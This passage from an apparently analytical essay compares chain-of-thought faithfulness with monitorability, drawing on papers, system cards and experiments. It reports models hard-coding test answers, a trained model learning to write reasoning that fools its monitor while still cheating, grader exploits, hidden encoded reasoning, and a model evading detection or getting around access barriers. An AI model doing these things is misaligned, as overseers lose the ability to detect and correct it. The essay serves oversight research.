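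The three conditions concern the route that information takes, so a chain of thought can meet them even if what it says is false. Suppose a model sees a hint for C, invents an argument for C, ends with "so the answer is C" and copies that letter into its reply. The chain of thought determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and editing the last line would change the reply. All three conditions hold, though the argument is false and the chain of thought never mentions the hint. A model could also use its text as a private code. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can hide reasoning in text that a human reader would not decipher.

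To exclude such cases, a definition has to take into account what the words mean. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tries to do this by dividing the information that predicts a model's response into two parts. It counts anything a reasoning step draws from the earlier text beyond its "semantic support" as unfaithful.

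## Monitorability: whether an observer can detect a behaviour

Monitorability is how much better than a baseline a specified observer can detect a specified behaviour from specified evidence. A remark in a coding agent's chain of thought can reveal a trick even if the remark does not reflect the model's computation.

All four details matter for the agent that hard-coded its prime numbers:

- Behaviour: a programmer who reads the code can tell that the function returns fixed values, but not whether the agent meant to cheat or misunderstood the request.
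- Observer: someone who can't program may see nothing wrong with the same code.
- Evidence: the test results alone reveal nothing.
- Baseline: if the agent hard-codes its answers in 90 tasks out of 100, an observer who is right 90% of the time may simply be saying "hard-coded" every time.

The observer is often another language model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that a weak monitor could detect more about a strong agent when the monitor had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought. Improving the monitor can therefore make an agent more monitorable without changing the agent.

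### Broad and narrow senses

"Monitorability" is ambiguous too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the word in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) for whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor, such as its chain of thought. Others apply it only to the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the text for legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). These scores are proxies that take little effort to obtain, because they don't require testing a monitor.

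OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model the company released in September 2026, uses both senses. It defines monitorability as the extent to which monitoring systems can detect misaligned or otherwise undesirable actions. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which the reasoning text contains incriminating information. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that saw different evidence:

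| What the monitor saw besides the inputs | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths of output |

Astra is less monitorable than Sol when the monitor reads the model's reasoning, but not when the monitor sees only the model's actions.

This makes equivocation easy. A developer might test a monitor that reads the raw reasoning, announce that the model is monitorable, and conclude that customers can monitor their own agents. The test doesn't support that conclusion if customers receive only a summary of the reasoning. Some monitoring is still possible when a model's reasoning is unreadable. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could recognize many highly destructive actions without any reasoning text. It is much harder to tell from actions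 alone whether a model that did badly on a test did so deliberately.

### How much reading the reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a monitor can gain from a chain of thought. They use four variables:

- *X* is the prompt.
- *Z* is the chain of thought.
- *O* is the model's output.
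- *Y* is the attribute the monitor is looking for, such as hard-coded answers.

The prompt influences the reasoning, the prompt and the reasoning influence the output, and the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. Anwar and colleagues then imagine two ideal monitors that know exactly how likely the model is to do each thing. One reads the prompt and the reasoning, and the other reads only the prompt. The difference in their accuracy is the uplift, δ, and it has a limit:

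0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

Here *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the information that the reasoning provides about the attribute beyond what the prompt provides. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the reasoning provides 0.02 nats, the uplift can be at most √0.04 = 0.2, so a monitor that is right 50% of the time from the prompt alone could reach 70% at best.

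The actual uplift may be smaller than the limit. Suppose an agent is equally likely to hard-code its answers or not, and half of its chains of thought raise the probability of hard-coding to 60% while the other half lower it to 40%. The reasoning then provides about 0.02 nats of information about whether the agent hard-codes, but a monitor that reads it is right only 60% of the time, an uplift of 0.1. This is the largest uplift that 0.02 nats allows. The proof uses a step that is looser than necessary, and tightening it lowers the limit to √(*I* ÷ 2).

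Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a monitor adds when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent hard-codes its answers in 10 of 1,000 tasks. Its reasoning looks suspicious in 30 tasks, and an overseer who inspects those 30 programs will find 9 of the 10 hard-coded ones. Yet the uplift in accuracy is zero. Even a suspicious program is more likely to be honest than not, so a monitor's best guess is "honest" every time, just as it would be without the reasoning.

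### Informative reasoning that does not help a monitor

A chain of thought can reveal a lot about an output without revealing what the monitor wants to know. Anwar and colleagues divide its information about the output into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The last term is information about everything in the output except the attribute. Suppose the agent randomly decides whether to hard-code its answers and, independently, whether to write its comments in English or French. If its reasoning mentions only the language, it contains 0.69 nats of information about the output but none about hard-coding, and the uplift is zero.

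Informative reasoning is therefore necessary for uplift but not sufficient. This matters for the argument that monitors can rely on the chain of thought whenever a model needs it to do a task. Such a model's reasoning must contain information about its output, but it may contain none about the misbehaviour.

Uplift compares reading the reasoning with reading the prompt, so a positive uplift doesn't show that the reasoning adds anything to what a monitor could learn from the code. An ideal monitor that reads the output does at least as well as one that reads only the reasoning, because the attribute depends on the output. But real monitors have limited ability, and they may learn from one sentence in the chain of thought what they would miss in a thousand lines of code. The analysis also leaves out attributes of the model, such as whether it suspects it is being tested.

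### Two ways a monitor can fall short

In this framework, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning must predict the model's output and then judge whether that output has the attribute. Anwar and colleagues call a failure at the first step an information gap and a failure at the second an elicitation error. They prove that a real monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where ε is no greater than the sum of the two errors.

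Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning, "Handle the known cases, return 0 otherwise." A monitor with an information gap may interpret this as a plan to check for invalid inputs before computing the primes. A monitor with an elicitation error predicts the two fixed values but does not flag them as a problem.

A developer can narrow the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and outputs, or remove it by using a copy of the agent's own model as the monitor, though the copy may still judge the trick acceptable. A more capable monitor, more computing time or better instructions can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to reason in a private code.

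### Training a coding model to satisfy a monitor

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simple Python problems. The model saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them. The researchers held back a third test to detect hard-coding. They had first shown the model examples of hard-coded solutions so that it would try both approaches. A second copy of Qwen read the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the code, and judged whether the solution was genuine.

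When the researchers also rewarded the model for being judged honest, it hard-coded less for about 400 training steps. It then learned to write reasoning that passed the monitor and went back to hard-coding. The monitor's accuracy and the amount of information the reasoning gave about the code both fell. The two measures were closely correlated over training (rank correlation 0.93).

The researchers then added a reward for informative reasoning, which requires no labels for good or bad behaviour. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions, each with its own chain of thought. The reward compares how probable a solution is given its own reasoning with how probable it is on average across all 16 chains of thought. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimated information is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 nats, before adjustments for length and scale. With this reward, the model stopped hard-coding,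 and the monitor was almost as accurate as when training directly rewarded reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

They also had a language model score the final chains of thought for coverage and legibility, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| What the training rewarded | Coverage | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the two tests | 0.81 | 4.00 |
| Passing the tests and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 4.00 |
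| Both of these and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.99 |

The reasoning was almost perfectly legible in all three cases, including the one where it misled the monitor. When the researchers began rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor, coverage doubled but the monitor became less accurate. A developer who relied on legibility or coverage as a proxy would have missed the drop in accuracy.

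Misleading reasoning can also appear when nobody rewards it. In another experiment, the model worked on difficult maths problems, and the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply when only the answer was rewarded. The model wrote what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw.

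A weakness of the reward for informative reasoning is that it measures only how well the model itself can predict the output from the reasoning. In an arithmetic task designed to encourage deception, one of five runs with this reward produced reasoning that the monitor could not decode, though the model also became much worse at arithmetic. When the prompt told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that predictable answers earned a higher score, the share of its chains of thought containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Anwar and colleagues classified only about 1% as deliberate gaming, and the information estimate rose only modestly.

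### Rare behaviour and false alarms

A monitor that looks accurate in a test can overwhelm its overseer with false alarms in use. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts point to a harmful action. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert will need about 841 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find the 90 harmful actions, and will still miss the 10 that raised no alert. The monitor's accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% of a monitor that never raises an alert.

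OpenAI avoids this last problem with a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A monitor that never raises an alert scores 0, and the one in the example scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The score would be the same if half of all actions were harmful, but about 99% of the monitor's alerts would then be true. To know how many alerts will be false, an overseer also needs to know how common the behaviour is.

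Security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. False alarms matter less if responding to an alert takes little effort. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives the example of having the agent generate a different action whenever the monitor flags one. A second monitor would also help. If it had the same error rates, re-examined every alert and made its mistakes independently, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. Two monitors that read the same text would probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

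OpenAI's own monitor raises serious alerts much less often than the one in the example. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and the monitor flagged 34 responses (0.063%) as seriously misaligned. Its false-alarm rate for serious misbehaviour on these tasks therefore cannot be much higher than 0.063%. We can't tell from this count how many serious cases the monitor missed.

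### Why the chain of thought may be a useful but temporary source of evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect that reasoning text will reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a task, or it may tend to do so even when it does not need to.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, has to write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation in which each step depends on the last. While the model computes one fragment of text, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes something down and reads it back. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can perform one step. A calculation of 200 steps then takes at least four passes, so the model has to write something down at least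 three times. People can usually read these notes because models learn from human writing before they learn to reason at length.

If the most dangerous acts require long planning, some of that planning should appear in the text. But the paper cautions that the visible part may look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. It adds that models may learn to do more reasoning in their activations, which would leave fewer tasks that require written reasoning.

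A mere tendency to think aloud is less dependable, but there is good evidence that it has helped with monitoring. Models that exploited flaws in their training or manipulated data have often written about it in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the chain of thought did better than monitors given only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

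Developers have commonly rewarded reasoning models for their final answers and not for the reasoning itself, so a model has had little incentive to make its reasoning look good. This is also why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the opportunity fragile. It describes four ways to lose it:

- With enough training on final answers alone, the reasoning may drift away from readable language, since the reward does not depend on anyone being able to read it.
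- Developers may start to reward the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, and so make it less revealing.
- Training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- New kinds of network may be able to reason at length in their activations without writing anything.

The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. It does not recommend that developers always preserve monitorability, because rewarding good reasoning might make models safer. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes the same allowance.

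OpenAI accidentally rewarded reasoning text while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

### Control over the reasoning text

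A model that can control its reasoning could make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 reasoning models had little of this ability. The researchers gave the models standard test questions and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during training.

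This measure, called controllability, is a proxy. It shows whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, not whether it would hide a plan of its own. Low controllability also doesn't guarantee high monitorability, because the reasoning can become less revealing even when the model isn't deliberately controlling it.

Six months later, the results for Astra were much less reassuring. Since shorter reasoning is easier to control, OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (fragments of text). Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of them, Sol in 16.1%, and an older model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, in 1.7%. The March figures covered reasoning of all lengths, so Astra's 60.9% can be compared with Sol's 16.1% but not with the 15.4% reported in March. Astra's controllability also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier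 pattern. OpenAI does not know why, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text and that a change of architecture is not responsible.

### What changed with Astra

Most of the decline in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. In several of OpenAI's tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. The gap remained in two others, where something the researchers had added to the task changed Astra's answers but its reasoning contained other justifications for them.

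Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. This weakens the argument from necessity, because if a model does not have to write out its reasoning for a task, a monitor may have only its actions to examine. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. When the researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, though much less often against monitors that could see its actions.

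Astra's higher score with action-only monitors is not entirely good news either. In some tests, its answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, it scored higher only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation.

OpenAI justifies releasing Astra mainly by its alignment, meaning that the model is less inclined to misbehave, and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It promises not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not specified the limit. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, praises much of what OpenAI says about the problem but argues that the company plays down how much monitorability it has lost.

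Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol depends on monitorability. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. But OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the two models misbehaved equally often and false alarms were negligible, the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That would be a steep drop in detection, so lower monitorability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Tests that score the models' actions also favour Astra. In one, Sol tried to get around barriers such as a denied access request in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

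## Experiments in which faithfulness and monitorability come apart

A chain of thought can describe a model's computation accurately but be too technical for a monitor to judge, or misdescribe the computation but still let a monitor detect misbehaviour. Li and colleagues, who rank evidence by its distance from the computation, ran two studies to test whether evidence for one property can substitute for evidence for another. Besides mechanistic faithfulness and monitorability, they define visibility and localizability. A model's reasoning is visible if an observer can see some of the text, even if that text is wrong or incomplete. A behaviour is localizable if researchers can trace it to a compact part of the model where an intervention changes it predictably.

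### A jury that misjudged security analyses

In their security study, Li and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-14B whether each of 200 pieces of code had a security flaw, what kind of flaw it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. They then fed the model's own text back into it and trained probes on the activations to detect whether the text contained each of three steps: identifying a flaw, tracing the flow of data, and assessing how exploitable the flaw was. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random text containing the step above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

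A classifier that saw only the words nearly matched the probes' high scores. The researchers recorded the activations with the text in the model's context, so the probes may have picked up only the wording. Their small advantage over the word classifier was no greater on the model's own text than on text by a larger model, DeepSeek-70B. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was the explanation that followed the chain of thought, not the chain of thought itself.

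An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. The researchers took the direction in the activations that the probe had learned for "identifies a flaw" and held the activations at their average value along it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they did the same with each of five random directions. The model also stopped identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 texts where it had done so before. This is weak evidence that the direction affects the answer (*p* = 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the texts, not corrected for multiple tests). The researchers could read a verdict both before and after the intervention in only 36 of the 59 cases, and they do not claim that the direction controls only this step.

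They then tested whether a monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, could judge the analyses. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. A team member who knew security analysis had already labelled each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partly correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (16) | 4 | 11 | 1 |
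| Partly correct (12) | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct (31) | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The jury agreed with the human in 25 of 59 cases, or 42%. Calling every analysis correct would have matched the human in 31 cases, or 53%. The jury also did worse than this baseline on analyses by two other models.

In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrongly claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit. The jury called the model's expert-sounding analysis correct.

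People could do better with the same material. A second expert, who received exactly what the jury had received, agreed moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), while the jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. A developer who blamed the jury's failure on unfaithful reasoning, and trained the model to write fuller accounts, would probably have been fixing the wrong problem.

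This conclusion does not depend on the weak causal evidence, because checking an analysis against the code and a reference answer doesn't require knowing how the model arrived at it. But the result depends on the jury and the cases. Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that a monitor had got wrong, so the jury might do better on ordinary ones. A jury of models from three companies scored 71% against the same 53% baseline (*p* = 0.033) when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and one of the three models cast a usable vote in only 15 of the 59 cases.

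### A monitor that could have ignored the reasoning

The other study by Li and colleagues used hints like those Young tested. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 exam questions with and without a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases it answered correctly without the claim and switched to the professor's answer with it. One question concerned a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem. The model correctly linked the speech to pilgrimage, but changed its answer to the rebuilding of trade routes when told the professor favoured that answer. When the user suggested the same answer as a personal opinion, the model did not switch.

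GPT-5.4 then acted as a monitor, classifying 22 cases by whether the model had switched, which it had in 11 of them. Given the question, the reasoning, the answer and the answer key, the monitor was right in all 22. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be as low as 85%, but this is still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

But the monitor did not need the reasoning. The model gave the professor's answer whenever it switched and the correct answer otherwise, so anyone with the answer key could have sorted the 22 cases by looking at the final letter. The experiment shows that the behaviour is monitorable, but not that the chain of thought makes it so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that the reasoning can help a great deal in other tasks.

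### Seven searches for a compact mechanism

Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the professor's influence takes effect. They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference for the correct answer this restored. If a site carried the influence, patching it should restore more of that preference in cases where the model had switched its answer than in similar cases where it had not.

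The researchers ran seven versions of this test. One scanned six layers at the last 24 positions of the input and found some promising sites. But when the researchers patched those sites at the same time, and when they tested sites on cases not used to choose them, restoration was no greater in the cases where the model had switched. In a scan of that many sites, some can look promising by chance.

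The tests may have found no compact site because the influence is spread over much of the network, or they may have missed a site that exists. The researchers do not treat the negative results as evidence that the mechanism is weak, because they limited each restoration score to between 0 and 1 and the scores were not fully comparable between cases.

The results also don't show that the chains of thought are unfaithful. A report that a parliament rejected a bill because most members disliked it can be true even though no single member decided the vote. Similarly, a chain of thought can correctly state that a professor's opinion swayed the model even if that influence is spread out within the model. About 73% of the chains of thought in the selected cases mentioned the professor, but without a successful intervention, the researchers could not check whether the opinion affected the model as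 described.

### Reasoning that computes and reasoning that rationalizes

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that to monitor a system in use, overseers need its chain of thought to be monitorable rather than faithful. They distinguish a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer the model has already reached from one that does part of the computation. They consider most of the well-known cases of unfaithful reasoning to be rationalizations, because the model could follow a simple hint without writing anything. When a task does require written reasoning, they argue, a monitor can see what matters.

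METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) supports this argument with an experiment. METR first corrected a weakness in the earlier hint tests, whose multiple-choice questions allowed lucky guesses. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 such questions twice without a hint, it corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. A researcher who had added a hint before that attempt might have concluded that the model used the hint and concealed it.

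METR used hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed ten times in a row, so if the model solved one after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. In one, a programmer's note gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out whether a clue required written reasoning, METR asked the model to solve just the clue, without writing out any reasoning. The clue counted as requiring written reasoning if the model was right no more than 1% of the time.

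The results depended heavily on the definition of faithfulness. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even with difficult clues. A relaxed definition requires only that the model show every major step of working out the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither acknowledged the clue nor showed those steps. Zaman and Srivastava also object to the strict definition in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a text which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short narrative can include everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

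METR then asked another model, o3, to detect the use of clues. This monitor saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used the clue and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the others. Even when the clue was trivial and the chain of thought often failed to acknowledge it, the monitor caught about 99% of the runs that used it.

An invented example from METR shows how a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful but still monitorable. A model fails to solve a problem, then writes that divine inspiration has told it the answer is 23. This account is unfaithful under either definition of faithfulness, but a monitor can see from it that the model did not calculate 23.

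The setting was artificial. To get enough cases, METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, and the wording of its prompts left odd traces in the reasoning that probably made detection easier. The honest runs had different prompts and used problems the models could sometimes solve, so the monitor may have recognized those differences as well as the use of a clue. METR says its results do not establish whether overseers can draw confident conclusions from reasoning text in real use.

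### A patient's sex in a diagnosis that needs reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, report failures that rationalization cannot explain. In their main example, Qwen3-8B reads a patient's record and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. The task is hard enough that the model often needs to reason to reach the right diagnosis.

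To measure the influence of one item in the record, such as the patient's sex, the researchers delete the sentence that states it and compare the results over many runs. If *p*₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the sentence and *p*₀ the share without it, then

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

is the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the item must have influenced. Suppose the model is right in 50% of runs with the sentence and 40% without it. *R* is then 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The true share may be higher, because the item may also have influenced some diagnoses that the model could have reached without it.

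A language model then reads the chains of thought behind the correct diagnoses to find what share use the item as a reason, rather than merely copying it from the record. The monitorability score is this share divided by *R*, capped at 1. If only 2% of the chains of thought use the patient's sex as a reason and *R* is 20%, the score is 0.1. Bürger and colleagues base their strictest claim only on cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so it cannot have settled on the diagnosis before reasoning.

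In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, and a medication field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. In another task, with 48 possible illnesses, the model often did not disclose the influence of age and sex.

The model might have needed the reasoning for some other part of the diagnosis, such as converting units, and used the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took chains of thought that the model had written when the item was missing from the record, and cut each one off where its answer had settled. They then added the item to the record, kept the reasoning and its activations fixed, and asked the model for its answer. The patient's sex had only about 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine field about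 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, although the text did not show it.

Bürger and colleagues do not know why. The item may slightly bias many steps, or the model may reason about it without writing that reasoning down. The explanation may also be innocent, because normal ranges for some blood tests may differ between men and women, and the model may apply the right range without saying so, as a doctor might.

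The method has other limits. It can show that an item influenced some share of the answers, but not which answers. It assumes that an item that changes the success rate by more than 8 percentage points is important enough that a monitorable text should mention it. Because it does not penalize false claims of influence, a model that named every item as a reason would get a perfect score. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless.

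### Refuted or narrowed?

These results refute the rule that a monitor can rely on the chain of thought whenever the model needs it to reach the answer. They leave open a narrower rule, that a monitor can rely on it when the misbehaviour itself takes long reasoning. Bürger and colleagues make the difference precise with four levels of necessity. Applied to a coding agent that cheats, they are:

- Level 0: the task and the cheat are both easy, so the agent needs no written reasoning. It can simply hard-code the answers to the tests.
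- Level 1: the agent needs reasoning to discover that it cannot solve the task, but hard-coding the answers after that takes no planning.
- Level 2: the possibility of cheating affects the reasoning that the agent needs, but no stretch of it is mainly about cheating.
- Level 3: the cheat is so complicated that the agent must spend many consecutive steps mainly on planning it.

The diagnoses reached level 2. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that Emmons and colleagues were testing level 3, where monitors did almost perfectly. They expect monitoring to work at that level if the planning is long enough, the text remains readable, and training has not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. Their results therefore narrow the claim by Emmons and colleagues, and agree with the proof by Anwar and colleagues that informative reasoning need not help a monitor.

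The narrower claim still covers some of the worst dangers. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge a model towards some harmful acts, but cannot support complex scheming. This is plausible, though an overseer may also care about the nudges themselves. A model screening job applicants can treat women differently without planning anything. METR itself lists such discrimination among the behaviours that a chain of thought may fail to reveal, along with flattery and subtle changes of behaviour during tests.

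The amount of misbehaviour that requires written reasoning may also shrink. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks that leading models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year.

### Training models to reason more briefly

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers train models to keep it short. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* measures how this training affects the faithfulness and monitorability of the reasoning text. The researchers trained three small models with methods that reward brevity in different ways, then compared the resulting 15 combinations of model and training setting with the original models.

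The study uses "faithfulness" to mean NSG, the predictive gain from reading an explanation. NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the models had become less consistent, not because the explanations had lost information. For example, Olmo3-7B originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After one kind of training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for those patients and in about a quarter of runs for patients with normal blood sugar. It still named blood sugar as the main factor in its reasoning, but NSG dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

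Monitorability was more robust. The researchers gave the models information about a user's opinions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that this had swayed the answer. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on OpenAI's g-mean² measure, although some wrote 70% less. Misleading remarks in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis, became harder to detect under the tightest length limit, and the score fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. One model often stopped mentioning the remark, while another began to present its conclusion as based on medical grounds and the remark as agreeing with it.

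Shorter reasoning did not always lower NSG. One method shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 65% and raised NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The study shows that predictive gain and monitorability can change independently, but it does not test mechanistic faithfulness. An inconsistent model might describe each of its decisions accurately and still be hard to predict, because it decides differently the next time.

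### Where the two properties still go together

The experiments support some differences between faithfulness and monitorability better than others. The security study gives good evidence that a monitor can fail because it lacks skill, since people did better with the same material. There is also good evidence from METR's experiment, in an artificial setting, that a monitor can succeed when the model's account is false or incomplete.

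None of these experiments establishes that a chain of thought was mechanistically faithful but unusable by a monitor. The security study comes closest, but its intervention is too weak to show that the text matched the computation. The evidence for a separation between monitorability and localizability is also only suggestive, because seven failed searches do not prove that there was nothing to find.

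The choice of tests may partly explain the contrast between reassuring results on monitorability and worrying ones on faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) points out that stress tests of monitors mostly cover explicit influences, while faithfulness studies also cover implicit ones, though usually in a narrow range of tasks.

Faithfulness and monitorability tend to fail together when a monitor has to determine why a model gave an answer from the chain of thought alone. A chain of thought that omits the influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis is a poor account of that diagnosis and useless for detecting the influence. The two can also improve together, as they did in the training experiments by Jia and colleagues.

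A monitor that can see the code, compare answers or repeat the task depends much less on the model's account. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) combines those two qualities into a single monitorability score. The score may be a fair guide to whether a monitor could learn from the text what influenced an answer, but it is poor at predicting whether the monitor will notice two hard-coded primes in a function it can read.

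## The argument that interpretability enables oversight, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. This system is interpretable.
2. If a system is interpretable, an overseer can tell whether it is acting wrongly.
3. If an overseer can tell whether a system is acting wrongly, she can correct it.
4. Therefore, an overseer can correct this system when it acts wrongly. In other words, she can oversee it.

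The conclusion follows only if "interpretable" has the same meaning in the first two premises. Suppose a developer calls her coding agent interpretable because it writes clear explanations of its work. Her customer agrees that he could catch an interpretable agent cheating, but he means an agent whose explanations are true. Both may be right, but it doesn't follow that he could catch this agent cheating. The argument needs a further premise, that clear explanations are true. This is the premise that most needs testing, and the ambiguity of "interpretable" does harm by letting people overlook it. Few people would accept it without evidence if they saw it written down, and for language models much of the evidence is against it.

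### The argument in each of the five senses

Giving "interpretability" one meaning throughout makes the argument valid, but its premises may still be false. The table shows the result for a large language model.

| What "interpretable" means | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person can predict the model | True of some behaviour | Fails for rare behaviour, or if the overseer doesn't know what the model should do |
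| Its parts have meanings | True of some parts | Fails if the list omits the part that matters |
| Someone can explain its outputs afterwards | True of almost any output | Fails if the explanation is false |
| An account matches its computation | Established for a few simple tasks | Fails if the overseer can't judge the account, or if it concerns something else |
| An observer can detect what it is doing | Depends on the behaviour, observer and evidence | True if detection is accurate enough |

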